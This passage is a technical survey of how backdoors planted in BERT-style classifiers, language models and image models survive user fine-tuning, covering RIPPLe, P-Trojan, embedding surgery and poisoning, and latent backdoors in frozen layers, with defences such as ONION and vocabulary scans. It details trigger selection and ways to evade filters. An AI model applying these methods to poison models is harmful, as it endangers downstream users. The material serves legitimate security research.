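The terms that the approximation leaves out predict the correct order. Suppose the backdoor's gradient is (1, 0) and the user's is (0, 1), so the first-order change is zero, and the backdoor's loss curves upward along the second weight with a curvature of 10. A step at rate 0.1 then raises the loss by ½ × 10 × 0.1² = 0.05, as much as the conflicting gradients did in the earlier example. This kind of damage grows with the square of the rate, so a step at rate 0.25 raises the loss by 0.31, or 6.25 times as much, whereas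 taking four times as many steps would multiply the damage by about four. That difference is much too small to explain by itself why the ASR fell 35 points in one case and 0.3 in the other, but the ASR can stay nearly the same as the loss rises, until the loss crosses the point where labels flip.

### P-Trojan: choosing the trigger to fit

RIPPLe adjusts the weights for a given trigger. In P-Trojan, an attack on language models posted in December 2025 and published at the AAAI conference in 2026, Cui and colleagues instead search for a trigger whose backdoor gradient already agrees with the gradient of the clean task. They then plant the backdoor by ordinary training on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples.

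The search looks for trigger tokens τ that maximise the cosine similarity of the two gradients:

τ* = argmax over τ of (G_b · G_c) / (‖G_b‖ ‖G_c‖)

G_b is the average gradient of the backdoor loss on triggered inputs, and G_c is the average gradient of the clean loss on ordinary inputs. The bars denote vector length, so the formula is the inner product divided by the two lengths. It equals 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposed. For (1, 0) and (−0.5, 1), it is about −0.45. The formula uses gradients with respect to the token vectors from the model's last layer, rather than its billions of weights, to keep the gradients manageable in size.

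The choice of trigger affects the gradients because the trigger tokens change the internal vectors for the whole input, so the change in weights needed to produce the attacker's answer differs from one trigger to another. P-Trojan searches for a trigger for which this change resembles what the model would learn from clean examples anyway. The attacker then has to use whatever string of tokens the search finds, whereas RIPPLe could plant a backdoor on company names, which people write without meaning to trigger anything.

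Cui and colleagues planted the backdoor in the film-review task of three models with 0.5, 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. The target output was a fixed refusal to answer. A simulated user then trained each model on 5,000 clean film reviews, as someone trying to clean it might, and afterwards on 5,000 mathematics problems and 467 programming tasks. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) at release and after each round of training. BadNet uses rare tokens as the trigger, while BadNet-CE searches for tokens that already make the target output more likely.

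| Attack | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama 3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 100% → 70% → 10% | 87% → 4% → 2% | 46% → 0% → 0% |
| BadNet-CE | 100% → 91% → 15% | 100% → 77% → 29% | 100% → 4% → 17% |
| P-Trojan | 100% → 100% → 99% | 100% → 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% → 100% |

BadNet-CE's trigger, like P-Trojan's, was found by search. The two triggers have the same length and work equally well at release, so the difference after fine-tuning comes from what each search optimized for. Being effective at release isn't enough to make a trigger last. Cui and colleagues measured the similarity directly for two of the triggers. It was 0.20 for BadNet, whose ASR fell from 100% to 70% after fine-tuning on the clean film reviews, and 0.60 for P-Trojan, whose ASR did not fall.

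P-Trojan held up in variations of the experiment on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Its ASR stayed at 100% after training on SST-5, where film reviews are labelled with five grades instead of two. A backdoor planted in the mathematics task, where the model must write out a solution, also kept an ASR of 100% through both rounds. When the user trained on mathematics and programming first and film reviews second, the ASR was 99% after the first round and 98% after the second.

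The results for clean accuracy are worse for the attacker. After both rounds in the original order, the 1.5-billion-parameter model with P-Trojan solved 41.0% of the mathematics problems, while a clean control solved 58.9%. It also classified 87.8% of film reviews correctly, against the control's 93.6%, so it doesn't meet the accuracy condition for survival. The damage disappeared when the order was reversed. The model then solved 58.2% of the mathematics problems and classified 93.8% of reviews correctly, and the backdoor's success rate was still 98%. The two smaller models also did about as well as their controls at mathematics.

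### Replaying old data and freezing old weights

A common way to keep a model good at an old task while fine-tuning it on a new one is replay, which mixes some examples of the old task into the new training data. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Cui and colleagues added 2,000 clean film reviews to the mathematics and programming round, a little over a quarter of the mixture. They compared this with training on mathematics and programming alone, and with FREEZE, a method that leaves part of the network unchanged.

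| Second round of training | ASR | Film reviews | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks only | 67% | 80.8% | 46.0% | 45.8% |
| With replayed film reviews | 100% | 87.8% | 41.0% | 46.2% |
| FREEZE | 100% | 95.0% | 58.2% | 9.8% |

Replaying film reviews that did not contain the trigger raised the ASR from 67% to 100%. The gradient argument predicts this kind of effect. P-Trojan's trigger fits the gradient of the film-review task, so each clean review in the mixture should push the weights in a direction that also supports the backdoor. Without those reviews, the user's gradients come from mathematics and programming, and the attacker did not fit the trigger to those tasks. A user who tries to preserve the attacked skill may therefore preserve the backdoor too.

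Part of the effect has a simpler explanation. The model trained only on new tasks had become poor at classifying film reviews, and a backdoor that depends on recognising a film review would weaken along with that ability. Replay would restore both even if their gradients had nothing special in common. But replay doesn't restore every backdoor. With the same model and replayed reviews, BadNet stayed at 0% and BadNet-CE rose only from 4% to 17%. The FREEZE result is weaker evidence about gradients, because weights that stay fixed keep whatever they stored. FREEZE also reduced programming accuracy to 9.8%.

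The 100% figures in the second round thus apply to a user who keeps training on the attacked task, which is realistic but favors the attacker. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the 67% is probably a better guide to what happens when the user moves on to other work. But even that figure was measured after a first round of training on 5,000 clean film reviews, which for P-Trojan may have reinforced the backdoor instead of weakening it.

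### From one step to thousands

The first-order formula describes one small step from the released weights. A user fine-tuning BERT on SST-2 takes about 6,300 steps, and both gradients change slightly after each one. A backdoor that was compatible with clean training at release can therefore conflict with it later, and neither RIPPLe nor P-Trojan controls whether this happens. P-Trojan is even further removed from the user's training because the attacker measures the similarity on the original model, before planting the backdoor.

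The user's optimiser can also affect whether fine-tuning weakens a backdoor. BERT's recipe uses Adam, which rescales the step for each weight so that weights with small gradients move almost as far as those with large ones. Suppose the backdoor's gradient is (1, 0.5) and the fine-tuning gradient is (−0.2, 1). Their inner product is 0.3, so a plain gradient step would strengthen the backdoor. If Adam makes both weights move equally far, the fine-tuning gradient acts like (−1, 1), the inner product becomes −0.5 and the same data weakens the backdoor. Kurita and colleagues found that their stronger attack had an ASR of 100% with both Adam and plain gradient descent, so a moderate difference between the optimisers' effects could have gone unseen.

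Cui and colleagues offer a theorem to carry the argument further. With D for the greatest distance between two of the last layer's vectors and β for a limit on the length of both gradients, it reads

|L_b − L_c| ≤ βD √(2 − 2 cos)

where L_b and L_c are the backdoor's loss and the clean loss, and cos is the cosine similarity. If the gradients agree perfectly, the right-hand side is zero and the two losses must be equal. This doesn't follow from the stated assumptions. The gradients (1, 0) and (0.5, 0) have a cosine of 1, but one loss changes twice as fast as the other, so a gap can open between them. The proof works only if the gradients are equally long, the two losses start out equal and the similarity holds everywhere along the way. The trigger search measures it in one place.

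A second result limits how much the backdoor's loss can rise when fine-tuning changes the weights by a total distance of Δ:

L_b(after) ≤ L_b(before) + (β/2)Δ² − υΔG cos

Here G is an upper bound on the length of the gradients, and υ is a constant that links the last layer's vectors to the weights. The last term is the benefit from alignment and grows in proportion to Δ, while the harmful term grows with Δ². Even with perfect alignment, the formula rules out a rise only when Δ is at most 2υG/β, which is consistent with the curvature example. The proof also treats all of fine-tuning as one step along the gradient of the attacked task, so it gives no guarantee for a user who trains on mathematics and programming, where a guarantee is most needed.

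BadNet's similarity of 0.20 doesn't fit the paper's explanation well. Cui and colleagues call it a misalignment that makes clean training conflict with the backdoor, but a positive inner product means that a small step of clean training should lower the backdoor's loss. The ASR still fell by 30 points. Perhaps the gradients agreed at the last layer but those of the weights didn't, or the agreement ended early in training. The sign of the initial similarity didn't predict the result, and two triggers on one model are too few to establish that its size does.

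*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* provides better evidence that the first-order quantities matter over thousands of steps. It measures gradient compatibility, the part of the clean gradient that points along the backdoor's gradient, and backdoor strength, which is higher when the backdoor's loss at release is lower. The study applied the same clean fine-tuning to many variants of one backdoored coding model that differed in both quantities. Among variants with compatibility close to zero, the weakest backdoors ended with an attack success rate of 23% and the strongest with up to 95%. Among variants of similar strength, survival generally improved as compatibility rose, with some dips.

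This supports the idea that clean training erases a backdoor when the two conflict, and also that a strong backdoor can withstand considerable conflict. But the study held each factor only roughly constant, and it measured compatibility on the same data it later used for fine-tuning, which a real attacker would not have. For ordinary backdoors, the study measured compatibility on the attacker's own clean data and found it was negative at all three model sizes. The backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model had the mildest conflict and survived best, at 20% compared with 7% and 8% for the others. It was also the strongest at release, so these cases can't show whether it survived better because of its milder conflict or its greater initial strength.

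The same study gives the only result here for P-Trojan beyond the small models in its original paper. The researchers adapted it to their 7-billion-parameter coding agent, with some overlap between the attacker's data and the developer's. After clean supervised fine-tuning, its ASR was 52%, compared with 40% for an ordinary backdoor and 80% for PersistBD, the study's own attack, which trains the weights for both strength and compatibility. Each attack was tested on 100 inputs, so the 12-point gain over the ordinary backdoor could be partly chance. A coding agent also differs from a film-review classifier in more than size, because its inputs are far longer and the backdoor has to produce an exact command. The drop from 100% to 52% therefore shows that an aligned trigger doesn't guarantee that a backdoor will survive, but not that P-Trojan gets weaker as models grow.

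## Backdoors stored in word embeddings

RIPPLe and P-Trojan are both designed to find a backdoor that clean training won't counteract. A simpler option for text models is to store much of the backdoor in the embedding of a rare word. Fine-tuning a classifier changes a word's embedding only if the word appears in the training data, so if the user's data never contains the trigger, fine-tuning leaves the trigger's embedding almost exactly as the attacker made it.

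### Why a rare word's embedding barely changes

The network reads only the rows of the embedding table that belong to tokens in the input. Write E_k for the row of token k and e_p for the vector at position p of a text. The gradient for that row is

∂L/∂E_k = sum of ∂L/∂e_p over all positions p that hold token k

If token k never appears in the training data, the sum has no terms, so the gradient is exactly zero at every step. Adam makes no difference, because rescaling a zero gradient still gives zero.

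Weight decay can still shrink the vector. This common addition to fine-tuning multiplies each weight by a number slightly below 1 at every step. With a learning rate of 0.00002 and a decay setting of 0.01, that number is 1 − 0.00002 × 0.01 = 0.9999998. Over 6,000 steps, roughly what the film-review user needs, the effect is

0.9999998^6000 ≈ 0.9988

After weight decay during fine-tuning, the trigger word's vector keeps about 99.9% of its length and still points in the same direction. Halving its length would take about 3.5 million training steps. Kurita and colleagues added a weaker weight decay of 0.00001 to the user's fine-tuning, and their strongest attack still flipped the model's label for every film review that contained a trigger.

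This arithmetic applies to AdamW, the usual version of Adam, which keeps weight decay separate from the gradient. If the software instead adds the decay to the gradient, Adam rescales the sum, and even a tiny decay can become a full-sized step. An unused embedding could then shrink much faster.

A trigger's embedding can lose its effect even if fine-tuning leaves it unchanged, because the layers that process it change. Suppose the trigger's vector is (2, 0) and a later layer multiplies it by the weights (1.5, 0), which gives a score of 3 for "positive". If fine-tuning changes those weights to (0.2, 1), the same vector gives a score of 0.4. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2021) gives this as the reason that fine-tuning can disable a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the user's data.

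### Embedding Surgery

Embedding Surgery, which Kurita and colleagues introduced alongside RIPPLe, gives the trigger a vector that the later layers are likely to keep processing in the same way after fine-tuning. It has three steps.

First, the attacker finds ten words that the model should associate with the target class. A simple classifier that only counts words gives each word i a weight w_i, which is high if the word points to the target. The attacker then ranks the words by

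s_i = w_i / log(N / (1 + freq(i)))

where freq(i) is the word's frequency in the training texts and N is their number. Dividing by the logarithm favours common words, which are more likely to mean the same thing in the user's data as in the attacker's. On IMDb the method chose "great", "excellent" and "wonderful", among others. Second, the attacker fine-tunes a clean model on the available data and averages the ten words' embeddings from it. The average should keep what the words have in common and cancel some of what is peculiar to each. Third, the attacker puts this average in the trigger's row of the table. RIPPLe then trains the whole network from that starting point, and the team calls the combination RIPPLES.

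The user's clean training helps the attacker, because the trigger's vector lies among those of words like "great" and "excellent", which a film-review classifier has to recognise as signs of a positive review. Fine-tuning may change how the layers process this region of the embedding space, but it has to keep the region associated with "positive".

The team tested the parts of the attack separately on SST-2 in the harsher setting, with the higher learning rate and smaller batches. The columns show which data the attacker had. In a clean control model, the labels of 6.3% of triggered reviews flipped.

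| Attack | SST-2 itself | IMDb | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery alone | 38.6% | 30.1% | 32.0% | 32.7% |
| Surgery with plain poisoning | 50.7% | 29.0% | 37.6% | 57.2% |
| RIPPLe, then surgery | 34.9% | 25.7% | 38.0% | 35.3% |
| Surgery, then RIPPLe | 63.1% | 52.8% | 50.0% | 55.8% |

With the user's own data, surgery alone did about as well as plain poisoning (39.5%). With proxy data, surgery did better than plain poisoning, staying at 30% or above while plain poisoning fell to between 10% and 26%. Switching to proxy data probably affected surgery so little because words like "great" are positive on every review site.

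The order of surgery and RIPPLe also matters. Surgery after RIPPLe scored close to surgery alone, presumably because the new vector replaced the one RIPPLe had trained the other layers to respond to. Surgery before RIPPLe gave the highest ASR with every dataset except Amazon, where surgery with plain poisoning scored slightly higher but left the classifier almost two points less accurate on clean reviews.

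Surgery also helped on toxic posts. In the harsher setting, RIPPLES had an ASR of 100% with the user's own data and 82% and 91% with the two proxy datasets, where RIPPLe alone never exceeded 67%. On film reviews with XLNet, RIPPLES reached only 28% to 40%, still well above the clean control's 12.9%.

### Changing a single embedding

Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings*, put the entire backdoor in the trigger's embedding. Their attack, Embedding Poisoning, changes 768 of BERT's 110 million weights. It starts from a working classifier f and looks for

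E*_k = argmax over E_k of the share of inputs x for which f(x ⊕ k) = y_T

where k is the trigger, x ⊕ k is the text with the trigger inserted, y_T is the target label, and x ranges over texts that don't already have that label. A share can't be optimised by gradient descent, so the attack minimises the ordinary classification loss towards y_T instead. Each step changes only the trigger's row and then rescales it to its original length, so that an unusually long vector doesn't give the attack away.

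The objective needs no term for clean accuracy because the network doesn't use the altered row when an input lacks the trigger, so its output is identical to the original model's. In the experiments, accuracy on SST-2 stayed at 92.55%. On IMDb it fell from 93.58% to 93.57%, a difference of two or three reviews in 25,000, probably because a few real reviews contained the trigger.

This also makes it possible to attack without any data from the task. The data-free variant inserts the trigger into Wikipedia text and trains the trigger's vector to produce the target label. Yang and colleagues justify this with a theorem that a trigger that works on every possible sequence of words also works on the user's texts. The attacker trains on only a sample of sequences, however, and can't be sure the trigger works on all of them. The attack still reached an ASR of 100% on SST-2, 98.6% on IMDb and 99.9%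 on Amazon reviews. Plain poisoning with the same Wikipedia text cut the film-review classifiers' accuracy to 62% on SST-2 and 50% on IMDb. The data-free attack was unsatisfactory on IMDb, whose reviews average about 230 words, when the sample texts had fewer than 50 words.

None of those results involved fine-tuning after the attack. In a separate experiment, the team fine-tuned the attacked models for three passes over clean reviews and kept the version with the best clean accuracy. The table shows the ASR afterwards.

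| Attacker's data → user's data | Clean control | Plain poisoning | RIPPLES | Single embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 → SST-2 | 7.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| IMDb → SST-2 | 7.2% | 94.2% | 99.5% | 100% |
| IMDb → IMDb | 8.7% | 98.6% | 98.1% | 98.8% |
| SST-2 → IMDb | 8.7% | 34.6% | 98.2% | 98.3% |

A single embedding can carry a backdoor through full fine-tuning. This backdoor survived no better than one planted with RIPPLES, but it preserved the model's accuracy better. On IMDb, the fine-tuned model was about 93.6% accurate, compared with 88.6% for RIPPLES and 93.4% for a clean control.

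But these conditions favored the attacker. Both datasets consist of film reviews with the same two labels, so fine-tuning put little pressure on the layers that process the vector to change how they do so. Keeping the most accurate version of the model may also have selected one from before the end of training. The experiment covered only attackers with the user's data or a proxy for it, so the data-free variant's high scores don't show that it survives fine-tuning.

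### When the user's data contains the trigger

If the trigger appears in the user's training data with correct labels, its embedding receives gradients that work against the backdoor. Kurita and colleagues therefore rule out common words such as "the" as triggers. Common words would also set off the backdoor by accident.

In *ONION*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020) include a test of how much the rarity of a trigger word matters. They planted backdoors in BERT by plain poisoning, with rare, medium-frequency or common words as triggers, and then fine-tuned the model on clean data. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) before and after fine-tuning.

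| Trigger words | Film reviews | Offensive posts | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 100% → 99.9% | 100% → 99.4% | 100% → 94.2% |
| Medium | 100% → 94.0% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Common | 93.3% → 65.6% | 98.9% → 96.0% | 100% → 94.4% |

The film review results fit the rare-word argument, but on the other two tasks common triggers survived nearly as well as rare ones. The number of trigger words may explain the difference, since the team inserted one into each film review, three into each post and five into each news story. Five common words in one story form an unusual combination, even if each word appears in the user's data. The network could learn to respond to the combination, and clean training on the separate words might not undo that. Plain poisoning also changes the whole network, so the backdoor didn't depend only on the trigger's embedding.

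A trigger only has to be rare in the user's fine-tuning data. Kurita and colleagues used the names of five technology companies, including Airbnb and Nvidia, as triggers. Their RIPPLES attack made the model classify every negative film review containing a trigger as positive, while its accuracy on reviews without triggers was 92%. Film reviewers seldom mention these companies. If a user fine-tuned the same model on business news, it would train on the names constantly, and the backdoor would be much less protected.

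### Filters that remove odd words

A meaningless string in the middle of a sentence is easy to notice. ONION, the defence that Qi and colleagues propose, uses the language model GPT-2 to measure each input's perplexity, which is high when the model finds the text hard to predict. It then removes each word in turn and calculates

f_i = p_0 − p_i

where p_0 is the perplexity of the full text and p_i is the perplexity without word i. If f_i is above a threshold, the word made the text much harder to predict, and the filter deletes it before the classifier sees the text.

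Against RIPPLES on fine-tuned BERT, the filter cut the ASR from 100% to 62% on film reviews, from 100% to 50% on offensive posts, and from 99% to 64% on news. Clean accuracy changed by less than one point. The remaining successes come mostly from triggers that the filter misses. In a test with a plain backdoor on film reviews, the filter left the trigger in place in 222 of 912 reviews, and the backdoor worked on all 222. When the filter removed the trigger, the ASR was 18%.

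*Fine-mixing* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested the same filter on both embedding attacks. The filter reduced the ASR of Embedding Poisoning to 20%, but the ASR of two versions of Embedding Surgery stayed above 50%.

An attacker can also evade the filter by placing two trigger words side by side. *BadPre* (2021) reports that ONION then failed to clean most triggered sentences, although it handled a single trigger word well. Removing either word doesn't lower the perplexity much, because the other still makes the sentence hard to predict. A company name in a sentence about that company should be even harder to catch, because it isn't out of place.

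### Comparing the embedding table with the official one

If the suspect model is a modified version of a well-known one, the user can subtract one embedding table from the other to see how far each vector has moved. An attacker can't hide the change by rescaling the trigger's vector to its original length, because vectors of the same length can still be far apart. For example, (3, 4) and (4, −3) both have length 5, but the distance between them is about 7.1.

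Ordinary fine-tuning also moves embeddings, and it moves those of frequent words furthest. Zhang and colleagues therefore divide the distance each word's vector has moved by the logarithm of the word's frequency in normal text. In one backdoored film-review model, the trigger scored 0.435, while every other word scored below 0.1. The user can then easily repair the model by copying the rows that look suspicious back from the official embedding table.

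The comparison requires a trusted copy of the same model, which doesn't exist if the attacker trained the published model from scratch. An attacker can also penalise changes to the trigger's embedding during poisoning, so that more of the backdoor ends up in other weights. Those weights receive gradients during fine-tuning, so the attacker gives up the main advantage of using embeddings. When Zhang and colleagues tried this, the ASR was still 100% after fine-tuning on 64 clean examples, which is very little training.

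### Scanning the vocabulary

A user without an official copy can look for triggers by testing every word in the vocabulary. Kurita and colleagues insert each word into a set of sample texts and plot how often it flips the label against how common it is. Some ordinary words, such as "excellent", also flip labels, but a rare word that flips nearly every label is suspicious. The triggers stood out clearly for film reviews and toxic posts but were harder to pick out for spam, where the attack was weaker. Yang and colleagues recommend much the same check against their own attack.

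*WeDef* (2022) uses a fixed version of this scan as a baseline for its own defence. The scan inserts each word into 100 clean texts and flags any word that flips more than 90% of the labels. With BERT's vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, that takes three million classifications, which is practical for a small model. But the 90% threshold would miss the RIPPLES backdoor that still flipped 63% of film reviews after harsher fine-tuning. The scan could also miss a trigger in long texts because it inserts only one word at a time, while Kurita and colleagues put 30 trigger words into each email.

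Using a trigger of more than one word takes the attacker little extra work but makes the scan much slower. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens has about 450 million pairs, so testing every pair takes 15,000 times as long as testing every token, and testing triples takes thousands of times longer again. Scanning single words does not help narrow down the pairs if the attacker has also trained the model to ignore each word on its own. Li and colleagues did this with combinatorial triggers, and the separate words no longer stood out in their version of the scan. A search guided by gradients might find a pair without testing them all, so such triggers may still be detectable.

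### Modern language models

All the survival tests of single-embedding backdoors described above used BERT classifiers. The rare-word argument is weaker for models that generate text. These models learn to predict the next token, and every training step lowers the probability of tokens that didn't come next. Many smaller language models use the same embedding table to read and predict tokens, so even the embedding of a word that never appears in the user's data gets a small gradient, which Adam may scale up to an update of ordinary size.

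Cui and colleagues found that a rare trigger didn't fully protect a plain backdoor. Its attack success rate fell from 100% to 70% after fine-tuning on clean film reviews. Plain poisoning spreads the backdoor through the network, so this result doesn't show whether a backdoor stored mainly in an embedding would survive better. Attackers have also adapted the embedding approach to newer models. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes EmbedX, which first finds a vector that triggers the behaviour and then moves the embeddings of real tokens towards it.

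Modern vocabularies also split many words into pieces. A rare word can consist of pieces that occur in ordinary words, and those pieces receive gradients even if the whole word never appears. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) tested six two-word triggers in SmolLM2-360M, a 360-million-parameter language model. Its method compares the fine-tuned weights with a reference. With two of the references, it recovered a piece of the trigger in all six cases, and with a third it did so in four. One recovered piece was "undra", from "Tundra". A recovered piece is a useful lead but may not be enough to repair the model. In one case, removing the embedding direction of a single piece left the trigger working and made the model worse on ordinary inputs, because other tokens shared that direction.

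*Backdoor Token Unlearning* (2025) also found that trigger tokens develop unusual embeddings, in this case when somebody trains only the embedding layer on poisoned data. Its defence worked against four attacks on smaller pretrained models, but the paper leaves open whether it would work on large language models.

Word counts in *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) suggest how rare a trigger must be. The word "petrichor", the smell of rain on dry ground, appeared in about 8 of every 100,000 entries in UltraChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. A fine-tuning set of 10,000 similar conversations would have a 45% chance of not containing it. The study rejected "petrichor" as a trigger because its attack requires the model itself to produce the trigger in an innocent-looking conversation, and the word is hard to elicit. Such an attack needs a more common word, whose embedding is more likely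 to change during fine-tuning.

In larger models, the trigger's effect may not depend on a single embedding. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that alternative trigger words often set off the same behaviour as the original, wherever they appeared in the prompt. This could make a backdoor easier to find by scanning, because more than one word could reveal it, but repairing a single row of the embedding table would be less useful.

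In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied triggers that make models with 1 to 24 billion parameters switch language. They identified the ten attention heads (the parts of a layer that pass information between positions) most involved in processing the trigger, and the ten most involved in choosing the output language. Depending on the model, three to six heads were on both lists. If a backdoor relies on parts of the network that the user's task also needs, fine-tuning may leave those parts largely intact, much as training on film reviews preserves the meaning of "great". The study concerns backdoors planted during pretraining, so it supports this explanation only indirectly.

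Some triggers involve no particular word. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) uses the length of the input as its trigger, though it notes that attacks on language models still commonly use rare tokens. The model gets the length from the signals that mark each token's position, so neither a scan of the vocabulary nor a comparison of word embeddings would find the trigger.

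## Backdoors in layers that stay frozen or barely change

Fine-tuning leaves a rare word's embedding unchanged because the user's data never contains the word. Much larger parts of a network also stay unchanged if the user freezes them, and users of early image models commonly froze all but the last layer or two. Yao and colleagues call the published model the teacher and the adapted one the student. Their latent backdoor sits in the layers that the user copies from the teacher to the student and never changes.

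Suppose a company downloads a teacher model that recognises celebrities and adapts it to recognise its own staff. The attacker wants the adapted model to mistake anyone wearing the trigger for one particular employee. An ordinary backdoor can't do this, because the teacher has no label for that employee and the company will discard the layer that assigns labels. The attacker instead ties the trigger to the employee's features, the vector that an inner layer produces for photographs of that person.

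### Planting a backdoor for a class that doesn't exist yet

The attacker first gives the teacher a temporary output layer that includes the employee, then retrains the teacher on photographs of the employee and other people. The other images must resemble those the student will classify. If the company plans to identify people by their irises, the attacker needs images of irises, even though the teacher was built to recognize faces.

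Next comes the trigger. A triggered image is

A(x) = (1 − m) ∘ x + m ∘ Δ

where x is the original image, m is 1 in the area that the trigger covers and 0 elsewhere, Δ holds the trigger's colours, and ∘ multiplies pixel by pixel. Yao and colleagues fix m as a square in the bottom right corner, covering 4% of the image. They then search for colours that bring the features of triggered images, at a chosen layer K_t, as close as possible to those of the target's real photographs. This search matters a great deal. When they tried 100 squares with random colours on traffic signs, the ASR stayed below 20%.

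The weights change in the third step. With the trigger fixed, the attacker trains the teacher to minimise

J(θ) = ℓ(y, F_θ(x)) + λ D(F_θ^Kt(A(x)), φ)

ℓ is the classification loss on a clean image x with its correct label y, F_θ^Kt is the output of layer K_t, and φ is the average of the target's features at that layer. D is the mean squared difference between two vectors, and λ sets the weight of D in the total loss. If φ is (0.9, 0.2) and a photograph of someone else with the trigger added produces (0.3, 0.8), D is 0.36. Training might move that photograph's features to (0.88, 0.21), which reduces D to 0.00025, while the first term keeps clean images in their correct classes.

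Finally, the attacker restores the teacher's original output layer. The published model then has exactly its advertised labels, so a scan that checks each label for a backdoor won't find one for the employee. In the instructions released with the model, the attacker recommends freezing at least the first K_t layers.

### How the student completes the backdoor

The company now trains the new layers on clean photographs of its staff, none of which contain the trigger. The frozen layers still turn photographs of the employee into vectors near φ, so the new layers learn to give vectors near φ the employee's name. This completes the backdoor, because the frozen layers also turn a triggered photograph of a stranger into a vector near φ, and the new layers give it the same name.

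If the two vectors were identical, no later training could undo this, because layers that receive the same input must produce the same output. The company couldn't train the model to reject the stranger without also training it to reject the employee. In practice the vectors match only approximately, so the later layers could learn to tell them apart, but clean data doesn't train them to do so.

Yao and colleagues state this as a lemma that a triggered image reaches the target class with probability equal to the student's clean accuracy. Their results don't match it closely. In the face test, clean accuracy was 91.8% but the attack success rate was 100%, perhaps because the attack pulls triggered images towards the average of the target's photographs, which may be easier to recognise than many of the individual photographs.

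They tested four tasks. In the digit task, the teacher was trained to recognize the digits 0 to 4 and the student 5 to 9. In the sign task, the teacher was trained on German traffic signs and the student on American ones. In the face task, the teacher was trained on one set of public figures and the student on 65 others. In the iris task, a face recognition model was retrained to identify 520 people by their irises. The last two columns compare students of the backdoored teacher with students of a clean one.

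| Task | Target images | Layers frozen | ASR | ASR with one target image | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with clean teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 45 | 3 of 4 | 96.6% | 46.6% | 97.3% | 96.0% |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 6 of 8 | 100% | 70.1% | 85.6% | 84.7% |
| Faces | 45 | 14 of 16 | 100% | 92.4% | 91.8% | 97.4% |
| Irises | 3 | 15 of 16 | 100% | 78.6% | 90.8% | 90.4% |

The attacker needs little data. In the face test, four images of each non-target person were enough for an ASR of 100%, and images of only two non-target people gave 83.6%. The digit network did worst with a single target image, and Yao and colleagues suspect this is because a small network has less room to rearrange its features.

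They describe the student models' accuracy as comparable to normal. This is true for three tasks, but the face model lost more than five percentage points, which a careful user could notice if they had a clean model to compare it with.

The table also doesn't report the ASR for students of a clean teacher. The attacker designs the trigger before changing any weights, so it might fool some of those students too, as an adversarial pattern would. This is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because the ASR fell to zero in the later test, where a pattern that fooled face models in general should still have worked some of the time.

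### Trials with pictures from the street and the web

In the first tests, the attacker's pictures of the target came from the same collection as the student's training data. Yao and colleagues then ran three trials in which the pictures came from elsewhere.

For traffic signs, they photographed American stop signs with smartphones (the paper gives the number of photographs as both 10 and 16). The ASR was 100% with all of the photographs and averaged 67.1% with one. For irises, they cropped the eyes out of five headshots found on the web, while the student trained on 160 phone pictures of eight volunteers. The ASR was 90.8% with all five images and 77.1% with one. For politicians, they used ten low-resolution headshots, while the student trained on frames from high-resolution videos of members of Congress. The ASR was 99.8% with all ten headshots and 90.0% with one.

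The experiment with politicians also tested the case where the attacker has to guess the target. An attacker who wants to impersonate the next president doesn't know who that will be, but can plant a separate trigger for each likely candidate. The attack success rate stayed near 100% for up to three targets and fell to 60% for nine.

In these trials, the attacker gets pictures of the target from realistic sources. The trials are less informative about the trigger, because Yao and colleagues don't describe putting a printed one in front of a camera, as BadNets did with a Post-it note on a stop sign. Glare, distance and viewing angle could all weaken a trigger that depends on exact colours.

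### Four defences

Yao and colleagues tried four defences on the face-recognition student. Neural Cleanse, which works backwards from each label to find a small pattern that produces it, can't be used on the teacher, which lacks the target label. On the student, it reconstructed a pattern quite unlike the real trigger. Fine-Pruning removes the neurons that matter least for clean images and then retrains the model. The ASR began to fall only after a quarter of the neurons had been removed, and by the end the student's accuracy was below 11.5%. Blurring every input damaged the trigger faster than the faces, but bringing the ASR under 20% pushed accuracy below 65%.

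The fourth defence, ignoring the attacker's advice and tuning more layers, worked. The backdoor was at layer 14 of 16. The ASR was 100% as long as the student froze at least the first 14 layers, but fell to 0% when training reached layers earlier than the backdoored one.

| Task | Backdoored layer | Layers frozen | ASR | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with clean teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 14 | 14 | 100% | 91.8% | 97.7% |
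| Faces | 14 | 15 | 100% | 91.4% | 97.4% |
| Faces | 15 | 15 | 100% | 94.0% | 97.4% |
| Irises | 14 | 14 | 100% | 93.0% | 94.4% |
| Irises | 14 | 15 | 100% | 89.1% | 90.4% |
| Irises | 15 | 15 | 100% | 90.8% | 90.4% |

Forgetting doesn't usually remove a backdoor this completely. BERT's backdoors often kept most of their ASR when the user trained every weight. The face network's shape may partly explain the collapse. Its layer 14 connects about 25,000 inputs to 4,096 outputs, so it holds roughly 100 million weights, which is most of the network. A user who tunes an earlier layer normally tunes this one as well. The attack also depends on a precise match between two sets of features, and nothing in the user's loss preserves that match.

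An attacker benefits from placing the backdoor as early as possible, because the user then has to tune more of the network to reach it. The earliest layers that worked were the first fully connected layer for digits, faces and irises, and the last convolutional layer for signs. Placing the backdoor any earlier sharply reduced the attack success rate. Early convolutional layers produce very long vectors, and the matching often failed to converge on them. Yao and colleagues expect that an attacker with more data and computing power could place it earlier.

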